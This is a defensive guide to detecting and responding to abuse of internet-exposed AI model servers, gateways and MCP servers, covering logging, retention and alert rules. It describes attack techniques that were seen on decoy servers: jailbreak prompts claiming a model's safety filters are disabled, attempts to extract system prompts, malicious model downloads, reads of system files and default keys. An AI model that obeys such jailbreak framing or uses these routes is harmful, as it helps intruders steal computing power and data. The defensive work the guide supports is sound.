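# Monitoring and incident response for exposed AI services

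## What an exposed AI service is and how it gets abused

A large language model is an AI system that writes text or code in response to a typed request, called a *prompt*. Most people use one through a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which runs the model on its own computers. Organisations and individuals can also run models themselves, because several developers publish their model files and free software can load those files and answer requests on anything from a laptop to a rack of graphics processors. They do this to keep confidential data in-house, save money or experiment. They also take on work that a provider's security staff would otherwise do, such as deciding who may use the server and detecting unauthorised use. An *exposed service* is one that strangers can reach from the internet, usually without logging in.

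### The parts, and the path of one request

An exposed AI service is built around a *model server*, a program that loads a model into memory, waits for requests over the network and returns the text the model produces. Ollama and vLLM are two common ones. Ollama's sample request consists of a web address ending in `/api/generate`, the name of a model and a question about the colour of the sky, with no user name or password.

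Larger installations often put a *gateway* such as LiteLLM in front of their models. A gateway accepts requests in one format and passes them on to several models, some on the organisation's own machines and some at paid providers. To use the paid providers, it must hold *provider keys*, the secrets that identify which account to bill.

A *document-retrieval system*, usually called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), lets a model answer from an organisation's own files. Software cuts the files into passages, a small "embedding" model turns each passage into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and a database stores the lists. An *MCP server* offers tools or data to AI models through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting them. A tool might be a calendar, a database query or a command line.

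Suppose an employee asks on the company's chat page how long customers have to return a damaged item, and whether order 4417 has been refunded. The chat application uses the embedding model to turn the question into numbers, then searches the database for the passages whose numbers are closest, in this case the returns policy. It adds those passages and a list of available tools to the question and sends the whole prompt to the gateway. The gateway checks the application's key, picks a model and forwards the prompt, either to a model server in the building or, with a provider key attached, to an outside company. The model first replies with a request to look up order 4417. A model only produces text, so the application carries out the request by calling the MCP server, which queries the order database. The application sends the result to the model in another prompt, and the model replies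 with the answer the employee reads.

Each step in that chain is a network connection, and any program along it can be exposed. The employee logged in at the chat page, but a stranger who can connect directly to the model server, the MCP server or the document database bypasses that login.

### How a service comes to be exposed

By default, Ollama listens on port 11434 at 127.0.0.1 (`localhost`), an address that only programs on the same machine can reach. The local interface requires no authentication, so the listening address is the only restriction on access. To use the model from a second computer, an owner sets `OLLAMA_HOST` to 0.0.0.0, which makes Ollama listen on every IPv4 address the machine has. Behind a home router, this may expose the server only to the home network, but on a rented server with a public address and no outside firewall, it exposes the server to the entire internet.

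A proxy or a tunnel can also expose a server without changing its listening address. Both accept requests from outside and forward them to a program that listens only locally. Ollama's instructions cover the web server nginx and the tunnelling services ngrok and Cloudflare Tunnel, but Cornelißen (2026), in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*, points out that none of the examples adds a login. The listening address still reads 127.0.0.1, so an owner who checks only that will wrongly conclude that the server is private.

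AI services are also commonly exposed through Docker, which runs programs in isolated packages called containers. A container has its own private network, and the owner has to *publish* a port before anyone outside the host can connect. Ollama's Docker example does this with the option `-p 11434:11434`. Docker's *Port publishing and mapping* explains that this form opens the port on all of the host's IPv4 and IPv6 addresses, which Docker describes as "insecure by default". Writing `-p 127.0.0.1:11434:11434` instead limits access to the host, although in Docker releases before 28.0.0, other machines on the same local network segment could still connect.

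The ufw firewall tool, which ships with Debian and Ubuntu, often does not protect a port published by Docker, although many owners assume that a firewall on the machine covers them. Docker's *Packet filtering and firewalls* explains why. Docker's address-translation rules first redirect a packet for a published port to the container. The ufw rules are in the chains that handle traffic to and from the host itself, so the redirected packet does not pass through them. As a result, ufw can list port 11434 as denied while strangers are using it. A firewall outside the machine, such as a cloud provider's network rules, still works because it acts before the packet reaches the host.

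Sometimes nobody in charge knows the service exists. Censys, a company that scans the public internet, attributes part of the growth in exposed AI software to coding assistants, which let developers set up a working server in an afternoon, often with permissive settings (Hinton, 2026, *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers*).

### Four levels of abuse

What strangers do with an exposed service falls into four levels, which call for very different responses.

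| Level | What the stranger does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Probing | Sends requests that only find out what the service is | Asks for the software version and the list of models |
| Unauthorised use | Runs prompts on someone else's service | Has the model write phishing e-mails |
| Tampering | Changes the service, for example by creating, copying, downloading or deleting a model | Makes the server download a model from an unknown address |
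| Host compromise | Runs commands on the machine, or in the container, where the service runs | Installs a program that mines cryptocurrency |

Security firms call unauthorised use of an AI service *LLMjacking*. Probing is far more common. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes decoy servers where only about 6% of visiting addresses ever sent a model a request to generate anything.

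Intruders don't have to work through the levels in order. On an open Ollama server, tampering takes no more skill than use, because the interface that answers prompts also accepts instructions to download, copy and create models. An attacker who exploits a flaw in a gateway can compromise the host without sending a single prompt. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026), written for Microsoft, examines attacks in which intruders exploited LiteLLM gateways, harvested credentials, set up persistent access and mined cryptocurrency. LLMjacking can also involve more than generating text for free. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports on an AI agent that attackers built to take over exposed models and use them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency.

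Data can leak at any level except probing, which normally reveals only an inventory. However, Ollama's replies to a probe can include a model's system prompt (the standing instructions an operator attaches to it), so anyone who probes the service can read any confidential information in those instructions.

When someone uses an AI service without authorisation, private data can leak through the model's answers. *Silent Brothers*, a study by Censys and SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security firm SentinelOne, gives the example of a stranger asking an exposed retrieval system which API keys appear in the codebase. If the system can search the codebase, it will answer. This kind of leak requires a retrieval system that strangers can reach, because a bare model server has no documents to search. SentinelLABS found hosts that paired chat models with embedding models, which suggests retrieval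 but does not show that strangers could reach the documents.

Tampering can leak data because creating or downloading a model makes the server read and write files. Ollama versions before 0.1.34 had a flaw, nicknamed Probllama, that let a malicious download reach files outside the model folder. Cornelißen notes that a newer flaw, CVE-2026-7482, lets strangers read data from the server's memory in versions before 0.17.1. An intruder who compromises the host can read whatever the service can, including configuration files and the keys in them.

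### How many services are exposed

Censys (2026) reported in October that exposed AI infrastructure had grown 63% in nine months. The count rose from 164,088 IP addresses in October 2025 to 267,915 in July 2026, across 44 products, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *The internet’s attack surface moves at very different speeds*. Model servers are a minority of these. The automation platform n8n, which people use to connect AI models to other services, accounts for 113,926 hosts. Sabin (2026), in *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks*, reports more than 54,000 control panels for OpenClaw, a self-hosted AI agent. If few addresses run both, the two products make up about three fifths of the total.

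For Ollama alone, SentinelLABS and Censys recorded a cumulative total of 175,108 hosts in 130 countries over 293 days of scanning. They saw 36% of the hosts only once, while about 23,000 persistent hosts produced most of the observations. More than half of the hosts were on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home internet providers. Home IP addresses often change, so one machine may appear in the total several times.

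Counts for a single day are much lower. An analysis on longform.social used data from Censys and a similar search engine, Shodan, to estimate that roughly 25,000 to 30,000 Ollama servers were exposed on 11 May 2026. Cornelißen reports that the security firm Rapid7 found 7,675 on one day in November. The drop from 175,000 to 7,675 is not evidence of a clean-up, because scanners differ in which ports they cover and how they remove stale entries (Durumeric, Clark and colleagues, 2025, *Censys*). In the May data, about a fifth of Ollama hosts were on a port other than 11434, so port coverage alone can change a total considerably.

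The number of exposed services also depends on which products are counted and whether the unit is servers or addresses. In May 2026 Censys counted 12,520 exposed MCP servers on only 8,758 addresses (Backlist, *Censys found 12,520 exposed MCP servers*, 2026). Counts that don't exclude decoys are too high, because a good decoy responds just as an open server would. Censys's July preview reported over 294,000 addresses for 43 products, up from about 183,000, but its final report lowered both figures by about a tenth. Censys excluded some hosts that were probably not real devices from the industrial-control part of the study, but that doesn't explain the change in the AI figures. The growth rate barely changed between the two versions, so it is more reliable than the totals.

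These totals don't count victims, and Censys cautions, as Hinton reports, that exposure alone does not prove a system is vulnerable or compromised. Its most alarming figure, that 76% of n8n servers with a readable version ran a release with a critical flaw, is based on version numbers, and some of those flaws can be exploited only under particular settings. A reachable service may also require a password, but Paganini (2026) reports in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* that only 2% of the 36,769 exposed AI endpoints found by Mysterium VPN researchers had a login at the web-request level.

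### What makes these services different to defend

A model server ties up expensive hardware for seconds or minutes with each prompt, whereas an ordinary web server needs very little computing power to send a page. When strangers use an exposed model server, the owner pays for the electricity. They can also crowd out legitimate users. By default, Ollama processes one request at a time for each model, queues up to 512 more and then returns an error, so a single heavy user from outside can block everyone else. If the owner has signed the server in to Ollama's cloud service, strangers can also add to the owner's cloud bill, because the local interface forwards cloud requests under the owner's account without asking the caller for a password.

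Closing the port immediately stops attackers from stealing computing power, but they can keep using a stolen provider key from anywhere until someone revokes it. Censys warns that one compromised LiteLLM gateway exposes the keys for every provider behind it, and attackers were already exploiting CVE-2026-42208, a LiteLLM flaw that requires no login. The number of exposed LiteLLM servers nearly doubled in the nine months Censys measured. An n8n server also stores the credentials for each service its workflows connect to.

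Staff paste contracts, source code and customers' personal details into prompts, which pass through several programs on the way to the model, and some of these may keep copies. Prompts also make abuse hard to recognise. Much conventional intrusion detection looks for malformed or hostile input, but a request to summarise the project roadmap looks the same whether an employee or a thief sends it. The defender has to judge by who sent the request, when and how often.

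SentinelLABS rates connected tools as the most severe risk in its survey, and found that over 48% of hosts advertised the ability to call them. That percentage probably overstates the danger. In Ollama, the label means a model can write tool requests in the right format, but the program that sent the prompt still has to carry them out. A stranger who prompts a bare Ollama server therefore gets back only text, not access to anyone's files. The risk is much greater when the exposed service is an agent that carries out the model's requests itself, or an MCP server, which takes instructions directly. The MCP servers that Censys counted in May required no credentials to connect.

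Owners also cannot count on a warning from outside. SentinelLABS could not determine the network type for 16% to 19% of its data, depending on the method, and it notes that security teams often cannot reach or shut down a server on a home connection or a small rented machine.

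## Which records to keep before anything goes wrong

The owner of an exposed service may never get a warning from outside, so the owner has to rely on records made at the time. After a suspected intrusion, the owner needs to know who connected, what they asked the service to do, whether they ran anything on the machine, and where any data went. No single log contains all of this information, and some of the necessary logs exist only if somebody turned them on beforehand.

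### What each source can show

The best single record of who connected is the access log of a *reverse proxy*, a program such as nginx that sits in front of the server. The standard nginx format includes the source address, time, request path, status code, reply size and the client software's self-reported name. It omits how long each request took, which is worth adding because a long request with a large reply probably generated text, while a short one was probably a probe. vLLM's *Security* recommends putting a reverse proxy in front of the server, partly for logging. vLLM's API key protects only certain paths, and a stranger can run prompts through `/invocations` without a key. The proxy logs the path whether or not the caller had a key.

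A proxy cannot log requests that bypass it, as can happen when Docker publishes the model server's port, but the model server's own log records them. If all legitimate traffic comes through the proxy, a line in that log with a source address other than the proxy's means that someone connected directly. Requests that arrive through a proxy or tunnel may all appear to come from 127.0.0.1, so an investigator needs both logs. Many servers can read the original address from a header that the proxy adds, but a client can put a false address in the same header, so the server should trust it only when it comes from the operator's own proxy.

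A gateway's usage table shows whose key was used for each request. The sample row in LiteLLM's *Spend Tracking* lists a hash of the key (a scrambled form that identifies the key without revealing it) next to the key's owner. The table covers only model requests made through the gateway, so it doesn't show when someone reads the database directly. In one intrusion Microsoft investigated, attackers took the database password from a LiteLLM gateway and used it to read the gateway's tables of models and keys. Microsoft found the theft in the record of programs that had run on the machine.

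A *process event* records that a program started, along with its full command line, the account it ran under and the program that started it. On Linux, the audit service auditd or a commercial security agent can collect these events. They are the main evidence of whether a stranger got from the AI service to the machine it runs on. In a compromise of the workflow tool Kestra, attackers fed a downloaded script straight into a command shell without saving it, so a later search of the disk would not have found it. Process events have limits. In a compromise of the document-retrieval system RAGFlow, the attackers' code ran inside the application's own process, and Microsoft could not establish which flaw had let them in.

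Records of outbound connections and name lookups show where data went and whether an attacker's command worked. A model server that runs local models seldom needs to connect to other machines except to download models and updates, so its outbound log should be short and easy to read. The security firm GreyNoise describes a campaign in which attackers misused Ollama's model download to make servers connect to machines the attackers controlled. The first trace in the RAGFlow case was also an outbound request, to an address supplied by the attackers. The application made the request without starting any other program, so process events alone would have missed it. The attackers ran code on the system several days later.

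Connections and DNS lookups are both worth logging. Some of the malware in the LiteLLM case connected directly to IP addresses, which requires no lookup. Other callbacks carried information in the domain name being looked up, and a lookup can reach the attacker even if a firewall blocks the connection that would normally follow.

Processor and graphics-card load can reveal work that didn't come from a logged request, such as when a machine is busy while its request log is empty. Operators of AI servers tend to watch the graphics cards, but the mining software Microsoft found was tuned for the main processor, so graphics-card load alone could have looked normal.

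Cloud audit logs record who changed the cloud account's settings, for example by opening a firewall rule or creating an access key. The entry for the firewall rule is often the best evidence of when the service became exposed. Amazon's audit service, CloudTrail, keeps these events for 90 days by default, but the owner has to turn on network traffic logs separately. Usage reports from AI providers are also worth keeping, because local logs will not show a thief using a stolen provider key from elsewhere.

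### What Ollama, vLLM and LiteLLM log by default

The three products differ most in whether they can connect a request to a person. The table describes current versions with default logging settings, unless a cell mentions a switch that changes them.

| | Ollama | vLLM | LiteLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the record is | System journal, `server.log` or container output | Program's console output | Database table `LiteLLM_SpendLogs` |
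| A line for each request | Yes | Yes | Yes, for successes and errors |
| Source address | Yes, though it may be the proxy's | Yes, though it may be the proxy's | If available |
| Prompt text | No; debug logging may add it | No; needs request logging and debug level | No; needs `store_prompts_in_spend_logs` |
| Token counts | No; only the caller receives them | Only averages over many requests | Yes |
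| Caller identity | Never; the local interface has no accounts | Never; the line does not show which key | Hash of the key, plus user and team |

Ollama's *Troubleshooting* gives the command `journalctl -u ollama` for reading the log on Linux, the file `~/.ollama/logs/server.log` for a Mac and the folder `%LOCALAPPDATA%\Ollama` for Windows. The log records each request's time, status, duration, source address and path, so it shows that someone called `/api/create` to create a model, but not which model they created.

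These logs are easy to lose. *Ollama Server Logs*, from support.tools, describes how Ollama on Windows renames old log files to names such as `server-1.log` and `server-2.log`. The Linux journal discards its oldest entries when it reaches its size limit. In a container, Ollama writes its logs only to the container's output, which Docker deletes with the container by default. An owner who upgrades Ollama by replacing the container therefore erases the logs without noticing.

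vLLM writes two kinds of log, which different settings control. The access log has a line for each web request, and the application log records what the program itself is doing. Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments* lists the access log as on by default, but Red Hat's *vLLM arguments reference* suggests switching it off in production to reduce delays. An owner who does this without a logging proxy in front of the server keeps no record of who connected. vLLM's *Logging Configuration* offers a milder option, `--disable-access-log-for-endpoints`, which drops only the lines for chosen paths such as `/health`. It drops them for every caller, so an owner who filters `/metrics` has no record in the access log of strangers who read it.

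vLLM's application log contains little about individual requests. In the forum thread *How to view the original request in v1*, one user of version 0.11.0 reported finding only status codes and average throughput. More detail requires `--enable-log-requests`, which is now off by default. An older release logged requests unless the owner disabled this, so old logs may contain more about callers than new ones.

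Prompts may not appear in the logs even when request logging is on. According to an automated answer in the forum thread *Vllm 0.16.0 version log changes*, versions since 0.11.2 write prompt text only at the debug level. The user who asked still got the model's answers and settings but no prompts. The likely cause is that both the user and the automated answer used the variable name `VLLM_LOG_LEVEL` instead of `VLLM_LOGGING_LEVEL`, which is the one vLLM reads. The surest way to find out what a server logs is to send a prompt containing an unusual made-up word and search every log for it. The test is worth repeating after each upgrade to confirm that wanted records exist and to catch prompts stored by accident.

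**LiteLLM** keeps the most by default. It records successful and failed requests but not their content, according to LiteLLM's *Getting Started with UI Logs*. The source address may be missing, because Splunk's *Collect metrics and traces from a LiteLLM AI Gateway (LiteLLM Proxy)* lists it only "if available". Two settings, `disable_spend_logs` and `disable_error_logs`, stop LiteLLM from writing these records to the database, so anyone taking over an existing gateway should check both.

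### A minimum set and a fuller one

A small operator, such as one person with a rented server, can get most of the benefit from five records:

- the reverse proxy's access log, with request duration added
- the model server's own log at its normal level, and the usage table if there is a gateway
- a log of outbound connections or, if that is too much work, of name lookups, which many routers and DNS filters can keep
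- processor and graphics-card load, measured about once a minute
- the usage reports of any AI provider whose keys are on the machine

The first two mostly require keeping logs the software already writes. If only one of the others is practical, it should be the outbound log, since it would have given the owner in the RAGFlow case several days' notice.

An organisation should add process events with full command lines, from both containers and the host. It should record changes to application files, scheduled tasks and the list of authorised SSH keys, because the intruders in Microsoft's cases altered all of these. It should also keep a separate log of connections and queries for the gateway's database. It should move cloud audit logs to long-term storage before the default retention period ends, and turn on network-traffic records for any machine with a public address. If the proxy logs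 a number for each request and the gateway and model server also log that number, an investigator can follow a request through all three without guessing from timestamps.

### Whether to store prompts

Metadata shows that a stranger used a model, but rarely for what purpose. Lenhard's decoy servers recorded one prompt that told the model it was an "offensive security engine" with every safety filter disabled, and asked it to reply with two words. In a metadata log, that request would look like a short greeting. Records of prompts and answers matter even more where the service can search an organisation's documents. If a stranger used the service to search customer files, these records may be the only evidence of which customers the leak affected. Without them, the organisation may have to assume that it affected every customer and notify them all.

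Storing prompts also creates a risk, because the store collects everything that staff have pasted into the service, including passwords. The security firm Dragos put fake secrets into about two million prompts that it sent to AI providers, and attackers used some of the secrets sent to three of them, according to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*. In some cases Dragos had asked the provider not to retain the prompt. The experiment tested outside providers, not an owner's own logs, but it shows that people who obtain prompts search them for credentials and try the ones they find. A gateway that stores a year of prompts therefore gives an intruder far more to steal than one that stores none.

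For most owners, storing only metadata is the better default. The argument for storing prompts as well is strongest where the model can reach confidential documents. An operator who can recognise a stranger's request as it arrives should block it, so storing only the prompts recognised as strangers' would miss most of the requests worth reading later, which are the ones nobody recognised.

Operators who store prompts can limit the damage from a leak. LiteLLM masks secrets that match known token patterns, but may miss a password written in an ordinary sentence. It can also keep content from a single key or team, such as the personnel department, out of its usage table, though any other logging tool connected to the gateway still receives the full text. Access to stored prompts should be narrower than access to ordinary logs. One way to restrict it is to encrypt each prompt with a public key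 and keep the private key on a different machine, so that an intruder on the gateway cannot read the prompts already stored.

Operators can also avoid keeping readable prompts by storing a keyed fingerprint of each one. This requires some custom code, but an investigator can still see that forty addresses sent the same prompt, or check the records for a prompt that researchers have published.

Short retention also reduces the risk, but LiteLLM's retention setting deletes whole rows. If an owner sets it to seven days, as in LiteLLM's example, to limit how long prompts are kept, it also deletes the addresses, keys and token counts. The owner therefore has to copy that metadata elsewhere first. Automatic deletion should stop as soon as anyone suspects an incident.

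### How long to keep metadata, and what it costs

Metadata takes little storage. Lenhard's 14 decoys received 426,832 requests in four weeks, or about 1,100 a day for each server. At 1 kB of metadata per request, that is roughly 400 MB a year per server. A working server will store more because it also has legitimate users, but even at 100,000 requests a day, a year of metadata comes to about 37 GB, which fits on an inexpensive memory stick.

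For LiteLLM, an estimate of 1 kB per row is too low. Each row normally includes a copy of the model's price and feature list, which is about 7 kB, so the same 1,100 requests a day would need around 3 GB a year. The owner can exclude that field, `model_map_information`, and LiteLLM states that nothing reads it from stored rows. It's better to keep the other fields, because without the team and user fields, for example, an investigator cannot trace the owner of a deleted key.

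Cost is therefore no reason to delete metadata after 30 days. Some artefacts stay on disk for months, and a suspicious file dated last March is much easier to explain if the request log for March still exists. A year is a reasonable retention target. Privacy is a better reason to set a limit, because source addresses and user names can count as personal data, and an organisation subject to European data-protection law needs a stated purpose and an end date for keeping them.

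Prompts can be far bigger. English text averages about four characters per token, so a coding assistant that sends 100,000 tokens of source code produces about 400 kB of text with each request. At 1,100 requests a day, that would be 160 GB a year.

### Why the logs need another machine and a common clock

An intruder who controls a machine can usually edit or delete any log on it. In Microsoft's three cases, the intruders ran programs from hidden files and used the names of system services, though Microsoft does not report that they altered or deleted logs. A gateway's records are at risk even if the intruder doesn't control the machine. LiteLLM's administrators can change the retention period from the web page without a restart, so an intruder with an administrator's password could shorten it to have old rows deleted.

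Each log line should reach another machine within seconds. A nightly copy is better than nothing, but it gives an intruder up to a day to erase evidence. The AI server's credentials should let it add lines but not change or delete them. Alternatively, the log machine can fetch the lines, so that the AI server needs no credentials for it. Either arrangement also protects the records from a failed disk, a replaced container or a hurried reinstallation. The receiving machine should raise an alarm when a source stops producing lines, because a stopped log can otherwise look like a period without incidents.

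Records from several machines are useful together only if their clocks agree. Suppose the proxy logs a request at 14:02:10, the model server starts a command shell one second later, and the shell looks up an unfamiliar domain name a second after that. The order suggests the request caused the rest. If the model server's clock is three minutes slow, the shell appears to start before the request arrived, and an investigator may discard the right explanation. Every machine should set its clock from a network time service and log in UTC.

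The timestamp format also matters. The sample log format in vLLM's documentation includes the month, day and time but not the year or time zone. vLLM's standard access line has no timestamp, so the journal or container log has to supply one. An investigator also needs to know which moment a timestamp refers to. nginx writes its line when a request finishes, so a prompt that took four minutes to answer appears four minutes after it arrived. The investigator can use the added duration field to calculate when the request arrived.

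### When the monitoring tool is itself exposed

Monitoring software can be as open to strangers on the network as the service it monitors. NVIDIA's *DCGM Exporter* describes a tool of the same name that collects measurements from graphics cards, including load, memory use, temperature and power, and publishes them on a web page for monitoring systems such as Prometheus to read.

Markovic (2026) reports in *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* that researchers at the security firm Lava found more than 2,000 servers whose exporter was open to the internet. In four scans between March and May 2026, these servers reported over 12,000 different graphics cards, worth an estimated $100 million. None of the servers required a login, so anyone could see which cards a server had and how busy they were. This information would help someone trying to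 steal computing power choose a target.

About a quarter of the servers also exposed diagnostic pages meant for programmers. Some of these pages hold a request open for as long as the caller chooses, and each open request uses memory, so enough of them at once could crash the exporter. Lava's team first blamed careless operators, then reproduced the behaviour with NVIDIA's unmodified official container. NVIDIA published a bulletin on 28 July 2026, and Markovic reported the research in October. The flaw, CVE-2026-47483, has a severity score of 8.2 out of 10. The entry by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47483* (2026), lists information disclosure and denial of service as possible results.

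The flaw does not let an attacker take over the machine, and *NVIDIA DCGM Exporter*, an advisory from Uganda's computer emergency team, CERT.UG, rates it only medium. But the advisory also warns that a crash disrupts both alerting and measurement. An intruder could crash the exporter before starting a heavy job on the graphics cards, and the owner's graph would show a gap instead of the load. Markovic's account of Lava's findings does not mention anyone using the flaw this way.

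Owners should update the exporter. AhnLab's *Security Update Advisory for NVIDIA (Networking Bluefield ConnectX) Products* (2026) lists 4.5.3 and 4.8.2 as the corrected versions but also lists 4.8.2 as affected, so it is safer to check NVIDIA's own bulletin. In a current settings file distributed by Chainguard, a company that packages container software, the diagnostic pages are off by default and require encryption or a login when enabled. To protect the measurements, port 9400, which the exporter normally uses, should accept connections only from the monitoring system. The same applies to vLLM's `/metrics` page, which vLLM's API key does not protect. Prometheus records whether each attempt to collect measurements succeeded, so an owner can set an alert for missing data as well as for high load.

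## Requests that should raise an alert

An *alert* is a message that someone must read and judge soon after the event. Strangers send an exposed AI service hundreds of requests a day, most of them only to find out what it is, and an owner who alerts on all of them will soon stop reading the alerts. The owner therefore has to decide which requests need prompt attention and leave the rest in the log until an investigator needs them.

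### What strangers send

In December 2026, Lenhard described 14 decoy servers that Vectoral, a company that sells fraud detection, had put online in late October. They imitated LiteLLM, vLLM and Ollama servers that let anyone run prompts or manage models. In four weeks they received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses. The first malicious request arrived within five hours, and within a week 700 to 1,000 different addresses were visiting each day.

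The table uses Lenhard's shares to divide the average of about 1,090 requests per decoy per day.

| Type of request | Share | Per decoy per day | Addresses in four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory (model lists, versions, health checks) | 76.5% | 833 | 9,853 |
| Hunting for secrets and configuration files | 7.5% | 82 | 1,362 |
| Exploits aimed at other software | 6.4% | 70 | 1,427 |
| Unauthorised use | 5.8% | 63 | 630 |
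| Jailbreaks and attempts to extract the system prompt | 1.8% | 20 | 32 |
| Probing for MCP servers | 1.4% | 15 | 2,161 |
| Tampering with models and admin routes | 0.7% | 8 | 342 |

Lenhard's text gives 2,161 as the number of MCP probing requests, but the table gives it as the number of addresses. The table is probably right, because 1.4% of the total is about 6,000 requests, and the shares would add up to less than 100% if there were only 2,161 requests.

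Vectoral collected this data for its own product and benefits if readers think abuse is common. Lenhard also doesn't explain how the company sorted requests into types. However, an academic study from the Technical University of Denmark supports the main finding. For *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) ran four Ollama decoys for 84 days and recorded 290,887 requests, or about 870 per decoy per day. About 79% of the requests were only for information about the server or its models.

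The two studies differ more on the rarer types. About 19% of requests to the Danish decoys tried to use a model, compared with under 8% in Lenhard's data, even counting jailbreaks. Tampering also varied widely between decoys. One Danish decoy received about 44 model-management calls a day, while the other three averaged little more than one. The table is therefore a guide to the scale of the problem, and owners should get the actual numbers from their own logs.

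### An alert budget

If a person needs two minutes to read and dismiss an alert, alerting on every request in the table would take 36 hours of work a day for one server, 28 of them for inventory requests. In practice, the person would check only some of the alerts. Someone who checked 50 a day at random would see about one tampering request every three days and miss over 95% of the tampering requests.

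Handling alerts for tampering alone would take about 16 minutes a day, and adding alerts for unauthorised use would bring the total to nearly two and a half hours. Combining repeated alerts from the same address also reduces the work. The Danish decoys, for example, received 3,832 requests to download a model, but these came from only 45 addresses.

For most services, a daily count of inventory requests is enough. If a service should have no outside callers, any successful reply to an outside address means that it is exposed and should raise an immediate alert, even if the request was only for the version number. The response is to close the access, so one alert is enough until that is done.

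On a real server, unlike a decoy, a login or firewall should also reject most strangers. The owner can only log the rejected requests and reserve alerts for those that got through.

### Which signals matter most

The table ranks signals for a server that has legitimate users. The first five all justify an immediate response, so their exact order matters less than the distinction between them and the last two.

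| Signal | Record that shows it | When to look |
|---|---|---|
| Model-management call from an unapproved address | Access log | At once |
| Download from a bare IP address or a tunnel | Request body or outbound log | At once |
| Model created from a system file path | Request body | At once |
| Admin or tool-test route called from an unapproved address | Access log | At once |
| Trivial or default key accepted | Proxy or gateway log | At once |
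| Test riddle or "which model are you" prompt | Stored prompts; partly token counts | Same day |
| Sudden growth in tokens or callers | Usage table or provider's report | Same day; at once for paid models |

Model-management calls come first because the models on a working server seldom change, and usually only one or two people change them. A single call from an address those people don't use is suspicious, even if the log doesn't show its contents. A stranger who can create models could also replace one that staff use. Checking the model list once a day is not enough, because a few visitors to the Danish decoys deleted models they had created.

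Requests to download models from unusual places are the next most serious. Strangers can misuse Ollama's model download by putting a web address in the request's name field, as in the campaign GreyNoise described. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Using Ollama's Model Downloader as a Server-Side Weapon* describes a few dozen such requests from three addresses in spring 2026. Each named a disposable callback address and set `"insecure": true`, which permits unencrypted connections. If the server connects, whoever runs the callback address learns that the server accepts strangers' commands and can reach the internet.

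Real servers also contain traces of such downloads. Cornelißen reports that 1,817 of the 7,675 open Ollama servers Rapid7 found in November listed models from a bare IP address and port. In a separate count, 1,721 had models from free tunnels or throwaway registries, though the two groups may overlap.

A request to create a model from a system file is almost certainly hostile, because the `from` field normally names an existing model. About 40 requests to Lenhard's decoys named a file such as `/etc/shadow`, which stores scrambled passwords on Linux. This signal ranks third because the attempt may well fail. Rapid7 found encoded file paths in the model lists of 55 servers, but this does not prove the attackers obtained the files.

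On a gateway, requests to admin and tool-test routes should rank highest for alerts. LiteLLM lets administrators test an MCP server before saving its settings, and the test can run a command on the machine. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes attackers who used a flaw in this feature, CVE-2026-42271, to install a cryptocurrency miner. Their script also returned a valid MCP reply, so the test appeared to succeed, and an owner who looked only for errors would have missed the attack.

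Attacks of this kind involve few requests. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports nearly 600 requests from eight addresses over six weeks, all aimed at another LiteLLM flaw that let attackers run code. That is about 14 a day across the whole sensor network, far too few to stand out on a graph of total traffic.

Attackers also try default and placeholder keys that owners may have left in place. In Zenity Labs' *Scanning for AI*, one address tried 40 key values, including LiteLLM's default `sk-1234`, in about 23,000 requests. Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, recommend alerting on attempts to use placeholders such as `sk-test` and `dev-key`. On a busy address, most of these alerts would be for rejected requests. An accepted placeholder is much more serious because anyone can guess it. Accepting one may also indicate a software flaw. Wiz saw attackers exploit CVE-2026-59822,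 which made LiteLLM's MCP gateway accept any key, even the single letter `x`. A proxy can compare each key with a short list of placeholders and log only whether it matched, which keeps real keys out of the log.

Test prompts show that someone is checking whether the model works and which model it is. The most common type in Lenhard's data was a riddle about sheep left in a barn, with different numbers each time so that a canned answer would fail. One client asked 6,408 times for the product of 17 and 19 in a fixed format. More than half of the prompts to the Danish decoys were simple arithmetic. GreyNoise recorded "How many states are there in the United States?" 27,778 times, and Stevens (2026), in *How many states are there in the United States?*, found the same question in a separate set of decoy logs.

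Test prompts from strangers do little harm, so responders can take a few hours to act on them, but not much longer. Cohen and Fogel found that one reseller of stolen access tested servers on average 2 to 8 hours after public scans found them. If the server answers a test prompt, heavier use may follow the same day.

Zenity Labs suggests watching for "hello" and "hi" as well as questions about the model's identity. On a server with real users, greetings would cause constant false alarms. Identity questions are more useful because they are less common. Zenity's decoys received only 446 identity questions in over three months, compared with roughly 60,000 greetings and version checks.

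Growth in tokens or callers comes last because it appears only after unauthorised use has begun, though an alert on it can still limit the damage. *LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security* (Tredger, 2026) reports a case, investigated by Google and its security subsidiary Mandiant, in which an attacker made over 500,000 calls in less than eight hours. The victim's bill was nearly $1 million, or about $2,000 a minute. A daily usage report would have arrived after most of the money was gone, while an alert within ten minutes might have limited the loss to about $20,000.

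### Four sample rules

The thresholds below are starting points for a small or medium-sized service. The first rule needs only an access log.

```
IF   the path is /api/create, /api/copy, /api/pull,
     /api/push or /api/delete, or starts with /api/blobs/
     (on LiteLLM: /model/new or /config/update, or
     starts with /mcp-rest/test/ or /guardrails/)
AND  the source address is not on the administrators' list
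THEN alert at once, at most once per address per hour
```

A single matching request should trigger the alert. Likely false alarms include an administrator working from a hotel and a deployment script on a newly rebuilt machine. The rule should not depend on the status code, because Ollama can report success when a download starts and send the error later in the same reply. The rule's most serious weakness is behind a proxy or tunnel, where every request may seem to come from 127.0.0.1. If that address is on the approved list, requests from outsiders will not raise an alert. The rule also misses an intruder who is using an administrator's computer.

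The second rule covers that last case in part, because it applies to every caller.

```
IF   the path is /api/pull, /api/push or /api/create
AND  the model name or the "from" field, after decoding, contains
     a web address, an IP address, a file path or "../",
     or names a registry that is not on the approved list
THEN alert at once, even if the caller is an administrator
```

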